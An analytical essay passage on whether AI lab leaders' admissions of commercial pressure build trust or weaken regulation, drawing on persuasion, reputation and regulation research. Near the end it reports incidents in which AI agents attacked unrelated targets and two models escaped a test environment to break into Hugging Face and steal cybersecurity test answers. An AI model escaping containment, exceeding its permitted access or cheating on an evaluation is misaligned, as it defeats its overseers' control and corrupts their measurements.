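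The effect is probably small, though. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) pooled six of the team's own experiments, with 1,573 students in total, and included studies that the team would otherwise have left unpublished. In the main experiment, 201 students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. He returned the money in every version of the story.

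| How students learned of the donation | Trust in Brian (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 |
| Brian revealed it and explained why he was speaking up | 5.63 |
| Brian revealed it and explained how his team had found the problem | 5.73 |

Across all six experiments, the correlation between confessing first and being trusted was only 0.13. Explaining the confession raised trust further, by about the same amount, although the explanations contained no new facts about the wrongdoing. Whether the wrongdoer had done anything to put things right made no measurable difference to trust. So a speaker can gain trust by talking about the decision to confess while saying little about the fault or any remedy.

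### Preparing people for a later attack

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine made from a weakened virus provokes the body's defences without overwhelming them. McGuire reasoned that a mild attack on a belief, together with arguments against the attack, would similarly lead people to build up defences.

*Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes how inoculation is supposed to work. A message first makes listeners realise that something they believe is open to challenge. Psychologists call this "threat", though it is closer to motivation than to fear. It then refutes the challenge, which gives listeners some counter-arguments and shows them how to make more. When they later meet a stronger attack, they argue back. Inoculation usually uses a *two-sided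 message*, which presents objections to a position as well as the case for it.

Listeners don't have to remember an inoculation message to be protected by it, and the protection can extend to criticisms it never mentioned. But the protection fades as people forget the arguments or lose interest in defending the belief, unless they get a "booster". Einwiller and Johar cite a 2010 meta-analysis in which inoculated people resisted attacks better than people who had heard only supportive arguments or nothing at all. The analysis couldn't confirm that people who feel more threatened are better protected, and researchers have since looked at other factors, including emotions, according to *Inoculation theory* (Compton, 2024).

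The quality of the refutation appears to matter. One experiment that Compton and colleagues review tested 2,167 Americans' responses to a misleading petition, which claimed that more than 31,000 scientists rejected human-caused global warming. On its own, the petition lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.48 standard deviations. A brief advance warning that political groups use misleading tactics had a protective effect of 0.33. A detailed rebuttal, which pointed out that the signatories included the Spice Girls, had an effect of 0.75.

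Einwiller and Johar tested inoculation as a company's defense against criticism. Consumer advocates had accused an electronics retailer, which the study calls Media Discount, of advertising bargains without stocking enough of them. Some members of a consumer panel saw a mock advertisement in which the retailer said it studied demand closely to keep enough in stock. In the inoculating version, the retailer first acknowledged the criticism. Other members saw no advertisement from the company. Ten days later, all the participants read the accusation in a mock newspaper article.

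People who strongly disliked the retailer believed the accusation less and were less inclined to spread it if they had seen the inoculating version. Loyalty already protected people who identified with the company. An earlier study by Wan and Pfau found almost the reverse: the message protected only people who already liked the company. It therefore isn't clear who is most susceptible. The retailer study also had a final sample of only 136 people.

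Einwiller and Johar present inoculation as a defence against false accusations, but the psychological process doesn't require the accusation to be false. The retailer's advertisement assured readers that the company tried to keep enough stock, which is different from showing that it did. If such an assurance can protect a company from a false charge, it could presumably also protect one from a true charge.

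### Companies that say they stand to gain

An AI leader who admits to commercial incentives is usually conceding a motive, which is rather different from conceding a banned donation or a damaging piece of evidence. In the closest experiment, published in 2003, Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier gave 160 students descriptions of good works by unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sportswear or health insurance (Coppock, *Coming Clean*, 2003).

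The software company, for example, encouraged its employees to tutor people who couldn't use computers and offered to pay for their time. In one version, it said only that it hoped to ease a major social problem. In another, it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software. Students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company's trustworthiness, sincerity and other qualities.

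The usual assumption was that people think less of a company when they believe it is acting for its own benefit. Forehand and Grier proposed that people object mainly to being deceived about that benefit. If so, people should not think less of a company that admits its motive. Their results depended on whether the reader had already noticed what the company stood to gain.

| | Company mentions only the public benefit | Company also admits its own benefit |
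|---|---|---|
| Self-interest is obvious to the reader | Lower ratings | No apparent penalty |
| Reader hasn't noticed the self-interest | No penalty | Lower ratings |

In the first row, students penalised the appearance of deception. In the second, the admission made them aware of something unflattering that they hadn't thought of. Grier advised companies to find out how sceptical their customers are.

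A company that cared only about its image would therefore admit what people already suspected and keep quiet about the rest. A forum needs close to the opposite, because the admissions that best protect the company contain the least new information. Olah's remark that labs feel pressure to stay commercially viable fits this pattern, since most people who follow AI had surely guessed as much. Amodei's figure for the cost of classifiers fits less well, because few outsiders would have known it.

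Olah's admission in the Vatican address was more damaging than the software company's admission about its tutoring scheme. The company admitted that a good deed would also be profitable, while Olah admitted that the pursuit of profit can get in the way of good deeds. Forehand and Grier didn't test an admission like his. Their students also had no history with the companies and no later conduct to judge.

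A related finding has more recently failed to replicate, which is another reason for caution. De Vries and colleagues reported in 2015 that people were less likely to accuse an oil company of greenwashing (exaggerating its environmental virtue) if it said it was investing in carbon capture for profit than if it said it was doing so for the environment. The effect was large, at 0.98 standard deviations, in their second experiment, which had only 46 participants. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated that experiment in Norway as part of a study with 516 participants. In the 174 directly comparable responses, the difference was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

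Løhre and colleagues also tested a version in which the company gave both motives, and asked people how they felt about the company in general. On a seven-point scale, the oil company scored 4.51 when it mentioned only the environment, 4.50 when it mentioned both motives and 4.12 when it mentioned only profit. Apparently, a company loses goodwill by talking only about money, but mentioning money alongside a public purpose makes little difference. AI leaders' admissions resemble the version with both motives. Olah, for instance, said he had chosen his work out of a desire to help humankind, and then listed the pressures on his company.

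The company's existing image might change this. Løhre and colleagues discuss research by Makov and Newman on companies with a green reputation, such as the clothing brand Patagonia. People rated environmental projects worse when they also made money for the company. Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, may be more like Patagonia than like an oil company. If so, its talk of commercial pressure could disappoint the people who think most highly of it.

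Together, these experiments give a weaker result than Forehand and Grier's alone. Admitting an obvious motive is usually safe for a company, but there is little good evidence that it wins much extra trust.

### Hypocrites who admit it

Critics also accuse AI leaders of hypocrisy, because they warn about a race while running in it. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) thought people dislike hypocrites for falsely signalling that they behave well, rather than for being inconsistent or weak-willed. They found that condemning bad behaviour makes a speaker look good, and does so more convincingly than a direct claim to behave well. People who condemn behaviour they engage in themselves then attract more blame than those who simply lie about how they behave.

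If people dislike hypocrites because of their false signalling, they should judge hypocrites who admit their fault less harshly, and they did. Jordan said, in remarks quoted by ZME Science (2017), that people judged these "honest" hypocrites no more harshly than those who did the same thing and never criticised anyone for it. The participants were judging fictional characters. In one of the studies, 619 people each read four scenarios, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

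People forgive an honest hypocrite for the hypocrisy but still blame them for the act itself. An AI leader who says "we face these pressures too" fairly answers the charge of pretending to be above them, but doesn't answer someone who thinks the company shouldn't be racing at all. Critics who focus on hypocrisy are therefore choosing the accusation that candour deflects best, and would do better to argue about what the company does.

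The honest hypocrites in these studies also admitted to doing what they had condemned. Olah admitted only to the incentives, not to anything Anthropic had done wrong because of them. If the company later turned out to have cut a safety test short to save money, some listeners might feel that he had warned them, while others might feel misled by his vague wording.

### Two passages by AI leaders

Olah began his address by saying that his point "may sound strange coming from the co-founder of an AI company", so his listeners knew the admission went against his interests before they heard it. He then explained that he was making it because the labs need critics outside their incentives. He spent much of the passage on his reasons for confessing and very little on any fault. In the experiments on Brian, that combination would have raised trust.

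He didn't argue that the incentives are harmless. He came closest when he said he believes many people at the labs sincerely intend to do right, but that answers the different charge that they are cynics. His admission isn't inoculation as McGuire defined it, because it included no refutation. It is also an imperfect case of stealing thunder, because critics had been talking about commercial pressure on AI companies long before May 2026. Forehand and Grier's research fits the admission better, because the effect they studied depends on the audience already knowing about the motive.

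In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He says that Anthropic has long informed the public about the risks and supported regulation, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". (Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage.) In the next sentence, he says that the company has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. He presents the three charges as criticism the company has endured for speaking up, without arguing against them here, so they support his picture of a company that tries to be cautious.

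Elsewhere in the essay he takes objections more seriously. People have long asked what anyone would do with the extra time from a slowdown. He agrees that there was no good answer in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but argues that researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He also discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He expects some readers to dismiss it because the damage was small or because only one company was at fault. He replies that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage, and that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These are proper two-sided arguments, and in the last reply he admits an awkward fact about his own company.

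Amodei even mentions that the labs would benefit from his plan, since coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The software company in Forehand and Grier's experiment made a similar disclosure, but Amodei offers his as a reassurance.

The sentence about hype and capture would inoculate readers only if they had some trust in Anthropic, or at least an open mind, and the sentence made them feel that critics might challenge their view of the company. They would also need a reply to the charges, from the essay or their own thinking. And when they later met the full criticism, such as a detailed argument that a rule Anthropic favoured would shut out smaller rivals, they would have to resist it more than similar people who had not read the sentence.

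Reading the essay closely cannot establish that last condition, because it concerns what readers think weeks later. The sentence might even backfire. A reader who had never thought about regulatory capture would learn from Amodei that people accuse Anthropic of it, much like the students who hadn't noticed a company's self-interest until the company pointed it out.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the matter. Researchers could give one group the essay as published, a second group the essay without the sentence, and a third group an unrelated article. Ten days later, everyone would read a strong critique of Anthropic's proposals, then say whether they believed it and whether they supported binding rules that the company opposes. Without evidence of this kind, the claim that Amodei is inoculating the public is only a hypothesis about his readers.

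### Honest speakers do it too

None of this shows that Olah and Amodei are using a technique. Raising objections to one's own case is an old and respectable habit. Teachers tell students to do it, scientists list the limitations of their experiments, and a decent witness mentions an old conviction before cross-examination. Sincere speakers have good reasons to address objections early. They have probably worried about them already, they know the audience will think of them, and they want to be fair.

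Amodei would also have looked worse if he had called for regulation without mentioning that people suspect his motives, because critics could have accused him of hiding the issue. If critics fault speakers both for mentioning an objection and for leaving it out, outsiders can't use that criticism to tell honest speakers from dishonest ones. As the earlier worked example showed, behaviour common to both should hardly change an outsider's opinion.

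Inoculation can be good or bad, depending on whether the belief it protects is true and whether the speaker describes the criticism fairly. Compton and colleagues recommend it to protect the public from false claims about vaccines and the climate. The people who warned readers about the petition were not manipulating anyone, because the petition was misleading.

This reply is right about intent, but it doesn't address the effect on the audience. Mock jurors softened their verdicts without knowing whether the defence lawyer was honourable or crafty, and a sincere chief executive could disarm critics just as well as an insincere one. Readers can still check whether a leader answers a criticism in as strong a form as informed critics make it. Amodei passes that test reasonably well on the question of extra time, but on regulatory capture he only names the charge. A stronger version would mention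 particular rules, who could afford to comply with them and when the company started asking for them.

### When the advantage disappears

Listeners stop giving credit for an admission when they see it as a tactic. Dolnik and colleagues found that admitting a weakness first, known as "stealing thunder", no longer worked once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the tactic had been used on them. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that announcing a crisis first helped companies only when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

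Critics of AI companies, or anyone else, could tell the public that an insider's admission was a public relations exercise. The insider would then probably lose the benefit of making it, even if the admission was honest. If this became the routine response, insiders would have less reason to admit faults, and outsiders would lose the informative admissions along with the empty ones.

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding by Krylova and colleagues that people who confess seem more credible when they probably wouldn't have been caught. An executive who admits a problem the day before a newspaper reports it should therefore seem less credible than one who was unlikely to be exposed. Outsiders can often check how likely exposure was by asking when the company learned of the problem and whether a journalist or regulator had already been in touch. The finding is harder to apply to a general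 remark about incentives, because nobody was about to expose those.

Reputation affects whether admitting a fault first helps, though researchers haven't fully worked out how. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found in three experiments that breaking bad news themselves helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. It made no difference for companies with a good one. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), a study of companies that report their own legal violations, also found that the effect varied with the company's record of social responsibility. If Fennis and Stroebe's results apply to AI labs, a widely distrusted lab would have more to gain from confessing than a well-regarded one.

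Partial admissions are the most relevant case for AI companies, but the evidence on them is only indirect. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues describe research by Nguyen and colleagues in which detailed confessions improved a wrongdoer's reputation more than vague ones, partly because they seemed more transparent. If people dislike hypocrites for sending false signals, they should also resent a confession that turns out to have left out the worst part. A lab that admitted shortening a test by a week, when it had shortened it by a month, would probably look worse than one that had said nothing. But people can react that way only if someone outside the lab finds out about the full cut.

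## How a good reputation affects regulators and public demand for rules

A company's good reputation may influence how closely officials watch it, which partly determines whether anyone discovers what its confession left out. *Reputation laundering* means using candour or good works to gain trust that conduct has not earned. If this works, people think better of a company after it does something admirable, such as giving to charity or admitting to bad incentives. Officials then consult it more often or treat it gently when it breaks a rule, and voters see less need for new laws, so the company faces less scrutiny than its conduct deserves.

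To establish laundering, researchers have to show that scrutiny fell and that the company's conduct didn't justify the drop. An inspector who visits a factory less often because the owner has fixed the leaks, for example, is making sensible use of limited time.

Nobody seems to have followed a single company through the whole chain, so the evidence on each link comes from different companies and different laws. Most of it concerns *corporate social responsibility*, meaning what companies do for society beyond their legal duties, rather than candour. For admissions, even the first link is uncertain, because the experiments on disclosure and on confessing first suggest that candour raises trust in some settings and lowers it in others.

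### Penalties for foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 American law, forbids companies from bribing foreign officials. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examined 131 cases under this law against publicly traded companies based in the United States, from 1989 to 2016. Nearly all such cases end in a settlement. Official guidelines tie the penalty to the revenue the company earned from its bribes but leave prosecutors plenty of room to bargain.

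The researchers took each company's social responsibility score from KLD, a firm that graded companies on about 60 indicators, including charitable giving and pensions. They compared each company with others in its industry, since oil companies naturally score worse than media companies. One point on their scale is one standard deviation of the scores of all the companies KLD rated in that industry and year.

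It may seem odd that reputation would matter when cases hardly ever reach a jury. But each side bargains with an eye on what a trial would bring. Suppose the guidelines suggest a penalty of $10 million. If talks fail, prosecutors expect to collect $4 million after their legal costs, and the company expects to lose $8 million, including its own. Both sides prefer any settlement between those figures, and the standard bargaining model predicts the midpoint, $6 million. In general:

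settlement = guideline penalty × (1 + *p* − *f*) / 2

Here *p* is the fraction of the guideline penalty that prosecutors expect to collect at trial (0.4), and *f* is the fraction that the company expects to escape (0.2).

Suppose both sides think a jury would go easy on a company known for its good works. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which a good impression in one area affects people's judgement in another. If *p* falls to 0.3 and *f* rises to 0.4, the settlement falls to $4.5 million before any juror hears the case. Prosecutors may also give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt. Companies seem to know that juries can be swayed. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cohen and Gurun, which found that companies facing jury trials directed advertising and good works to the places where their jurors were likely to live.

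Companies that scored one point higher paid about 30% less, or $6.6 million on an average penalty of $22 million. This could be because responsible companies commit milder bribery. To account for that, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's home state. Companies tend to score higher in states with more law than other states of similar population, but the length of a state's code should have little to do with how serious an employee's bribery in China is. When the researchers used only the differences in scores explained by code length, the estimated reduction rose to 65%, or $14.3 million.

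Those percentages are somewhat too high, because they are really differences in logarithms. A difference of −0.65 corresponds to a reduction of 48%.

| How the researchers estimated the effect of one point | Difference in logarithms | Reduction in penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, penalty as a share of bribe revenue | −0.25 | 22% |
| Direct comparison, holding bribe revenue constant | −0.30 | 26% |
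| Using state legal codes, penalty as a share of bribe revenue | −0.65 | 48% |
| Using state legal codes, holding bribe revenue constant | −0.44 | 36% |

Even the lowest figure is large, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The researchers knew the bribe revenue in only 83 of the cases and estimated the rest, mostly from the size of the bribe. States with longer codes also have higher earnings and pay their judges more, although adjusting for such differences didn't shrink the effect. An earlier version of the research, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the reduction at only $2 million.

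Responsible companies don't seem to have earned this leniency by cooperating more with prosecutors. Hong and Liskovich found no correlation between social responsibility and cooperation, and the later paper found that high scorers were no more likely to have reported their own bribery. This is fairly good evidence that a reputation gained in one area can lead to lenient treatment in another.

Hong and colleagues think the differences in scores mainly reflect expensive actions, such as funding a pension plan. Anthropic's spending on safety research might earn it similar goodwill, but nothing in these cases suggests that a speech would. Prosecutors can also be lenient only where there is a law to enforce, and most of the standards that AI leaders say competition threatens are not yet law.

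### Access to policymakers

A company might also use its reputation to influence the rules before anyone enforces them. Werner (2015), in *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, argues that American policymakers use a company's reputation for social responsibility as a shortcut when deciding which companies to let take part in policymaking. He expected the effect to vary with how politically active the company already was and with the policymaker's party.

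A good reputation could plausibly help a company get meetings with officials, since they can't investigate everyone who asks. But large companies tend to have both lobbyists and charitable foundations, so it is hard to tell which of them secured the meeting. Kollman and Favotto's *In Good Company?*, a study of the United Kingdom, notes that policymakers there and in other democracies consistently meet business more than other groups, but that researchers know less about which companies get access. Van den Broek's *CSR Opens Political Doors* questions whether a good record has such a simple effect in the European Union. This link is less well supported than the one between reputation and lenient penalties.

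Officials would want to talk to frontier AI labs even if the labs had terrible reputations, because the labs know things about their models that governments don't. Reputation is more likely to affect whose advice officials follow. A reputation for caution can also work against a company. Anthropic, for example, lost classified work at the Pentagon because of the same restrictions on use that support its reputation for caution. This fits Werner's expectation that it matters who is judging the company.

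Access to policymakers also doesn't always reduce scrutiny. An executive who testifies before a committee has to face awkward questions in public, while one who meets a minister privately can shape a bill without answering any. Only the public hearing resembles accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Voluntary action and demand for rules

Companies can also weaken demand for a law by appearing to solve the problem themselves. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments that measured how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped the researchers reach activists.

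Relatively modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter government regulation, even though activists and officials know the subject better than most voters. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports experiments on six environmental issues, so the result isn't peculiar to one of them. Because these were experiments, they support a causal claim better than Werner's argument about access does. But participants were responding to a particular programme at one moment, whereas a real campaign for a law lasts for months or years, which gives critics time to point out how little the companies have offered.

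In a Stanford GSB account of the research (2019), one of the researchers said that companies may be trying to signal that they have the problem under control and that onerous rules are unnecessary. He gave the example of stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices fall sharply and may help prevent a tax.

If companies head off a law by limiting the harm themselves, society may get much of the law's benefit without paying for a regulator. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activists, companies and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delay could be particularly harmful with AI, because a company can release several new models while legislators wait to see whether its promises work.

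Companies may also take voluntary measures to encourage tighter rules. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied voluntary pollution reductions, list several possible motives, including deterring environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards and encouraging tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. Amodei's call for legislation on safeguards such as classifiers could help raise rivals' costs, but it would hardly deter lobbying for tighter standards.

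An admission like Olah's also differs from a voluntary programme. A programme implies that companies can control themselves, while Olah warned that incentives will influence even well-meaning people. Taken at face value, his warning is an argument for rules. The findings of Malhotra and colleagues apply more directly to the labs' promises, such as their own safety policies or the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

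Admissions and promises could be more persuasive together than separately. A lab that says "we know we can't be trusted to police ourselves, so we have hired an outside assessor" may sound more credible than one that only announces the assessor, though this is only a guess about how audiences would react. If the assessor can't see the important records or publish its findings, the admission has made a weak substitute for regulation more convincing. Legislators can guard against this by judging the assessor's powers separately from the admission.

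### Companies that reported their own violations

Research on pollution gives the hopeful hypothesis some of its best support, because there regulators eased off companies that had confessed, and for good reason. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, describes the terms:

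- The company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the agency announces an inspection.
- It must normally fix the problem within 60 days and take steps to prevent another.
- It must give the agency the documents it asks for.
- Violations that cause serious harm, or that repeat a recent one, do not qualify.
- The company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the law.

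A regulator can offer a lower fine for confessing without encouraging violations, as long as the fine is no lower than the penalty a violator would expect without confessing. Suppose a factory that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of being caught and would then pay $100,000, so its expected penalty is $20,000. If the agency charges factories that confess exactly $20,000, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, and the agency saves the cost of inspecting those that confess. If it charges them only $5,000, some factories will find it cheaper to break the rule and confess than to comply. The economists Kaplow and Shavell made this argument in 1994.

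*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a voluntary report as a sign that a company was policing itself, and shifted their enforcement effort elsewhere. Companies that reported violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance. The paper concludes that the lighter enforcement was warranted, which suggests that these companies were not just trying to look responsible.

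The companies chose whether to report, so the confession itself may not have caused the improvement. A manager who has just decided to clean up a factory might report an old violation as part of the same effort. An inspector deciding where to go next can still treat the report as a sign that the factory is likely to do better, but persuading reluctant companies to confess may not reform them.

#### Fear of getting caught

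The threat of enforcement seems to have mattered. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, an earlier draft of their research, Toffel and Short (2007) reviewed the few studies of why companies turn themselves in and concluded that companies are most likely to do so when they fear discovery. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for extra attention. By contrast, Toffel and Short found very little effect in studies of programmes that ask companies to go beyond the law or that industry bodies run.

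The EPA's experience is therefore a poor precedent for replacing regulation with admissions. The agency already had laws, inspectors and fines, and it offered to reduce penalties that companies had reason to expect.

#### Strategic confessions

Some companies may have used the policy more cynically. In Stafford's data on hazardous waste, facilities that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and the drop was larger for those with poor records. Toffel and Short's draft on the Clean Air Act found nearly the reverse: inspectors reduced their scrutiny most at facilities with strong records. The studies cover different laws, which may explain the disagreement. If Stafford's pattern is more typical, self-reporting reduced inspections most at the companies that most needed them.

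Stafford also cites Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that more than 90% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. They speculated that some companies confess to small faults as "red herrings", to discourage inspectors from looking for large ones. But the policy itself could produce the same pattern. Companies have to repay whatever they saved, so the discount is worth most for paperwork violations, where they saved very little.

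An AI lab could create a red herring by publishing a frank account of a minor lapse while saying nothing about a major one. Outsiders can guard against this by asking how the lab chose what to disclose. A lab that reports every departure from its testing policy has much less freedom to be selective than one that chooses which to report.

Olah's address would not have qualified for anything like the Audit Policy because it named no violation. A closer equivalent would require a law on safety testing. A lab that had cut short a required test could then get a smaller fine by telling the regulator within three weeks, handing over the records and running the test again. If the EPA's experience is any guide, labs would use such a scheme mainly when they thought the regulator might find out anyway.

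### Ambitious talk and greenwashing

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that it can be useful for companies to profess ideals they don't yet meet, because this creates expectations that others can hold them to. For example, an employee who wants a longer safety test can quote the chief executive's own words. If critics punished every gap between words and deeds, companies might promise less instead of doing more.

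Critics of greenwashing reply that the company gets the credit immediately, while the improvement may never come. The bribery cases give them some support, because prosecutors were more lenient with respected companies that had paid bribes. If a reputation for responsibility mainly gave people a higher standard to apply, we would expect prosecutors to have been harsher. This isn't a direct test, because KLD scored what companies did as well as how they looked, and because a company can fund its pensions properly without ever having spoken out against bribery.

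Whether aspirational talk increases accountability depends largely on whether anyone can tell when the company has broken its word. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed sets a standard, but the company could release a model early and still say it had tried. If Anthropic promised to run its classifiers on every model above a certain level of capability, and to announce within a week if it switched them off, a former employee could show that it had broken the promise. Aspirational talk is most useful when it becomes more specific and easier to check, and critics can press for that without deciding whether the speaker is sincere.

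The defence of ideals also doesn't fully apply to admissions. A company that announces an ideal invites people to expect more of it, but saying that its staff will always be influenced by commercial pressure may lead people to expect less, so that a later lapse seems regrettable but unsurprising. Olah's request for critics counters this effect because it implies a standard that the labs can fail, though he left others to define that standard.

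### Public opinion on AI

Polls show little sign that AI leaders' candour has reassured Americans. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. Both came after months of warnings and admissions from the leaders of the largest labs.

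The polls count against the strongest version of the weakening hypothesis, in which candour makes the public content. But like Gallup's surveys, they can't isolate the effect of the admissions. The 64% of Americans who said AI was moving too fast might have been 70% had the leaders kept quiet, which would mean their candour calmed people, or 58%, which would mean it alarmed them. Nobody knows which, and people were also hearing about jobs, data centres and cyberattacks.

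Warnings and admissions may also have moved public opinion in different directions. An executive who says that AI could escape human control gives people a reason to want it slowed down, while one who admits to commercial pressure might make them trust that company more. A poll about the speed of AI would mostly reflect the effect of the warnings. People can easily think that AI in general is moving too fast but that one candid lab is the exception, which is what a lab trying to launder its reputation would want them to think.

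People who say AI is developing too fast may not support a particular law. They might prefer a pause by the companies, a treaty or a ban on some uses, and they may care more about other issues when they vote. Participants in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments had to consider government regulation alongside a voluntary alternative, which is closer to the choice legislators face.

Researchers could adapt that design to AI fairly easily. They could tell some people that one lab had admitted to commercial pressure, others that every leading lab had, and others that the labs had also promised to hire outside assessors. They would then ask everyone whether they supported a regulator with the power to block a release. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that the promise would reduce support most when every lab had made it. There is no good basis for predicting whether the admission alone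 would raise or lower support.

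## How legislators, courts and employees use admissions

Once an admission is public, the speaker cannot choose who quotes it. Employees can quote it when they criticize their employer, legislators can cite it in support of a bill, and lawyers can read it to a jury, all without knowing whether the speaker meant it. It is hard to tell how much admissions influenced these people, though, because they were also alarmed when AI models broke into real companies' computer systems in the summer of 2026.

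### Two letters from employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that the companies' governance structures were not enough to change this. Employees knew things that regulators didn't, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved legal conduct.

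The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

Whistleblower bills followed in Congress and California in 2025, but the letter was not the only possible cause. A few weeks before it appeared, journalists had revealed the terms under which Kokotajlo and other employees leaving OpenAI could lose their shares, which gave legislators a concrete abuse to fix.

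The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it, in case this became necessary.

| | Right to Warn, 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
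|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 on the first day, later more than 1,200 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 of the first 1,134 (24%) |
| Incentive described | Money to be made by avoiding oversight | Pressure not to slow down alone |
| Asked to act | AI companies | The US government |

The first-day figures for 2026 come from a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Mowshowitz relays a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). He thinks senior people were much more likely to sign. Amodei and Olah both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

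Their support made the statement harder to dismiss, but it also suggests that the statement accused no one of much. The 2024 signatories had said that their employers gained from escaping oversight, whereas the 2026 signatories blamed a race that no single company could stop, which a chief executive can say without much embarrassment. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but thought the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names even though their bosses had signed, but some may have wanted to avoid strangers online rather than their managers.

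A security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may also have persuaded many people to sign the statement. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the statement to this incident. The organisers had probably started before the news broke, since collecting a thousand signatures usually takes more than a few days.

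### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Most of the attention went to his warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he also made an admission about incentives. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety.

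He gave up Anthropic shares to make the admission. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left the company after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told her that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut ..." His resignation was therefore good evidence of sincerity, but he had no particular decision for a forum to investigate.

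Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their ideas, including a "kill switch" to shut down any AI system, a pause in advanced development, and a select committee on AI. House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had only four days left in session before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

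BNN Bloomberg's *AI could kill all humans* (2026) noted that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by lab employees. The difference was probably due to timing rather than Coxon's eloquence. Lawmakers had spent the summer reading about models breaking into companies, and some were already working on legislation. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said in late July that he had been preparing an AI bill "for quite a while". The incidents seem to have made Congress receptive, and Coxon gave members a reason to speak that week.

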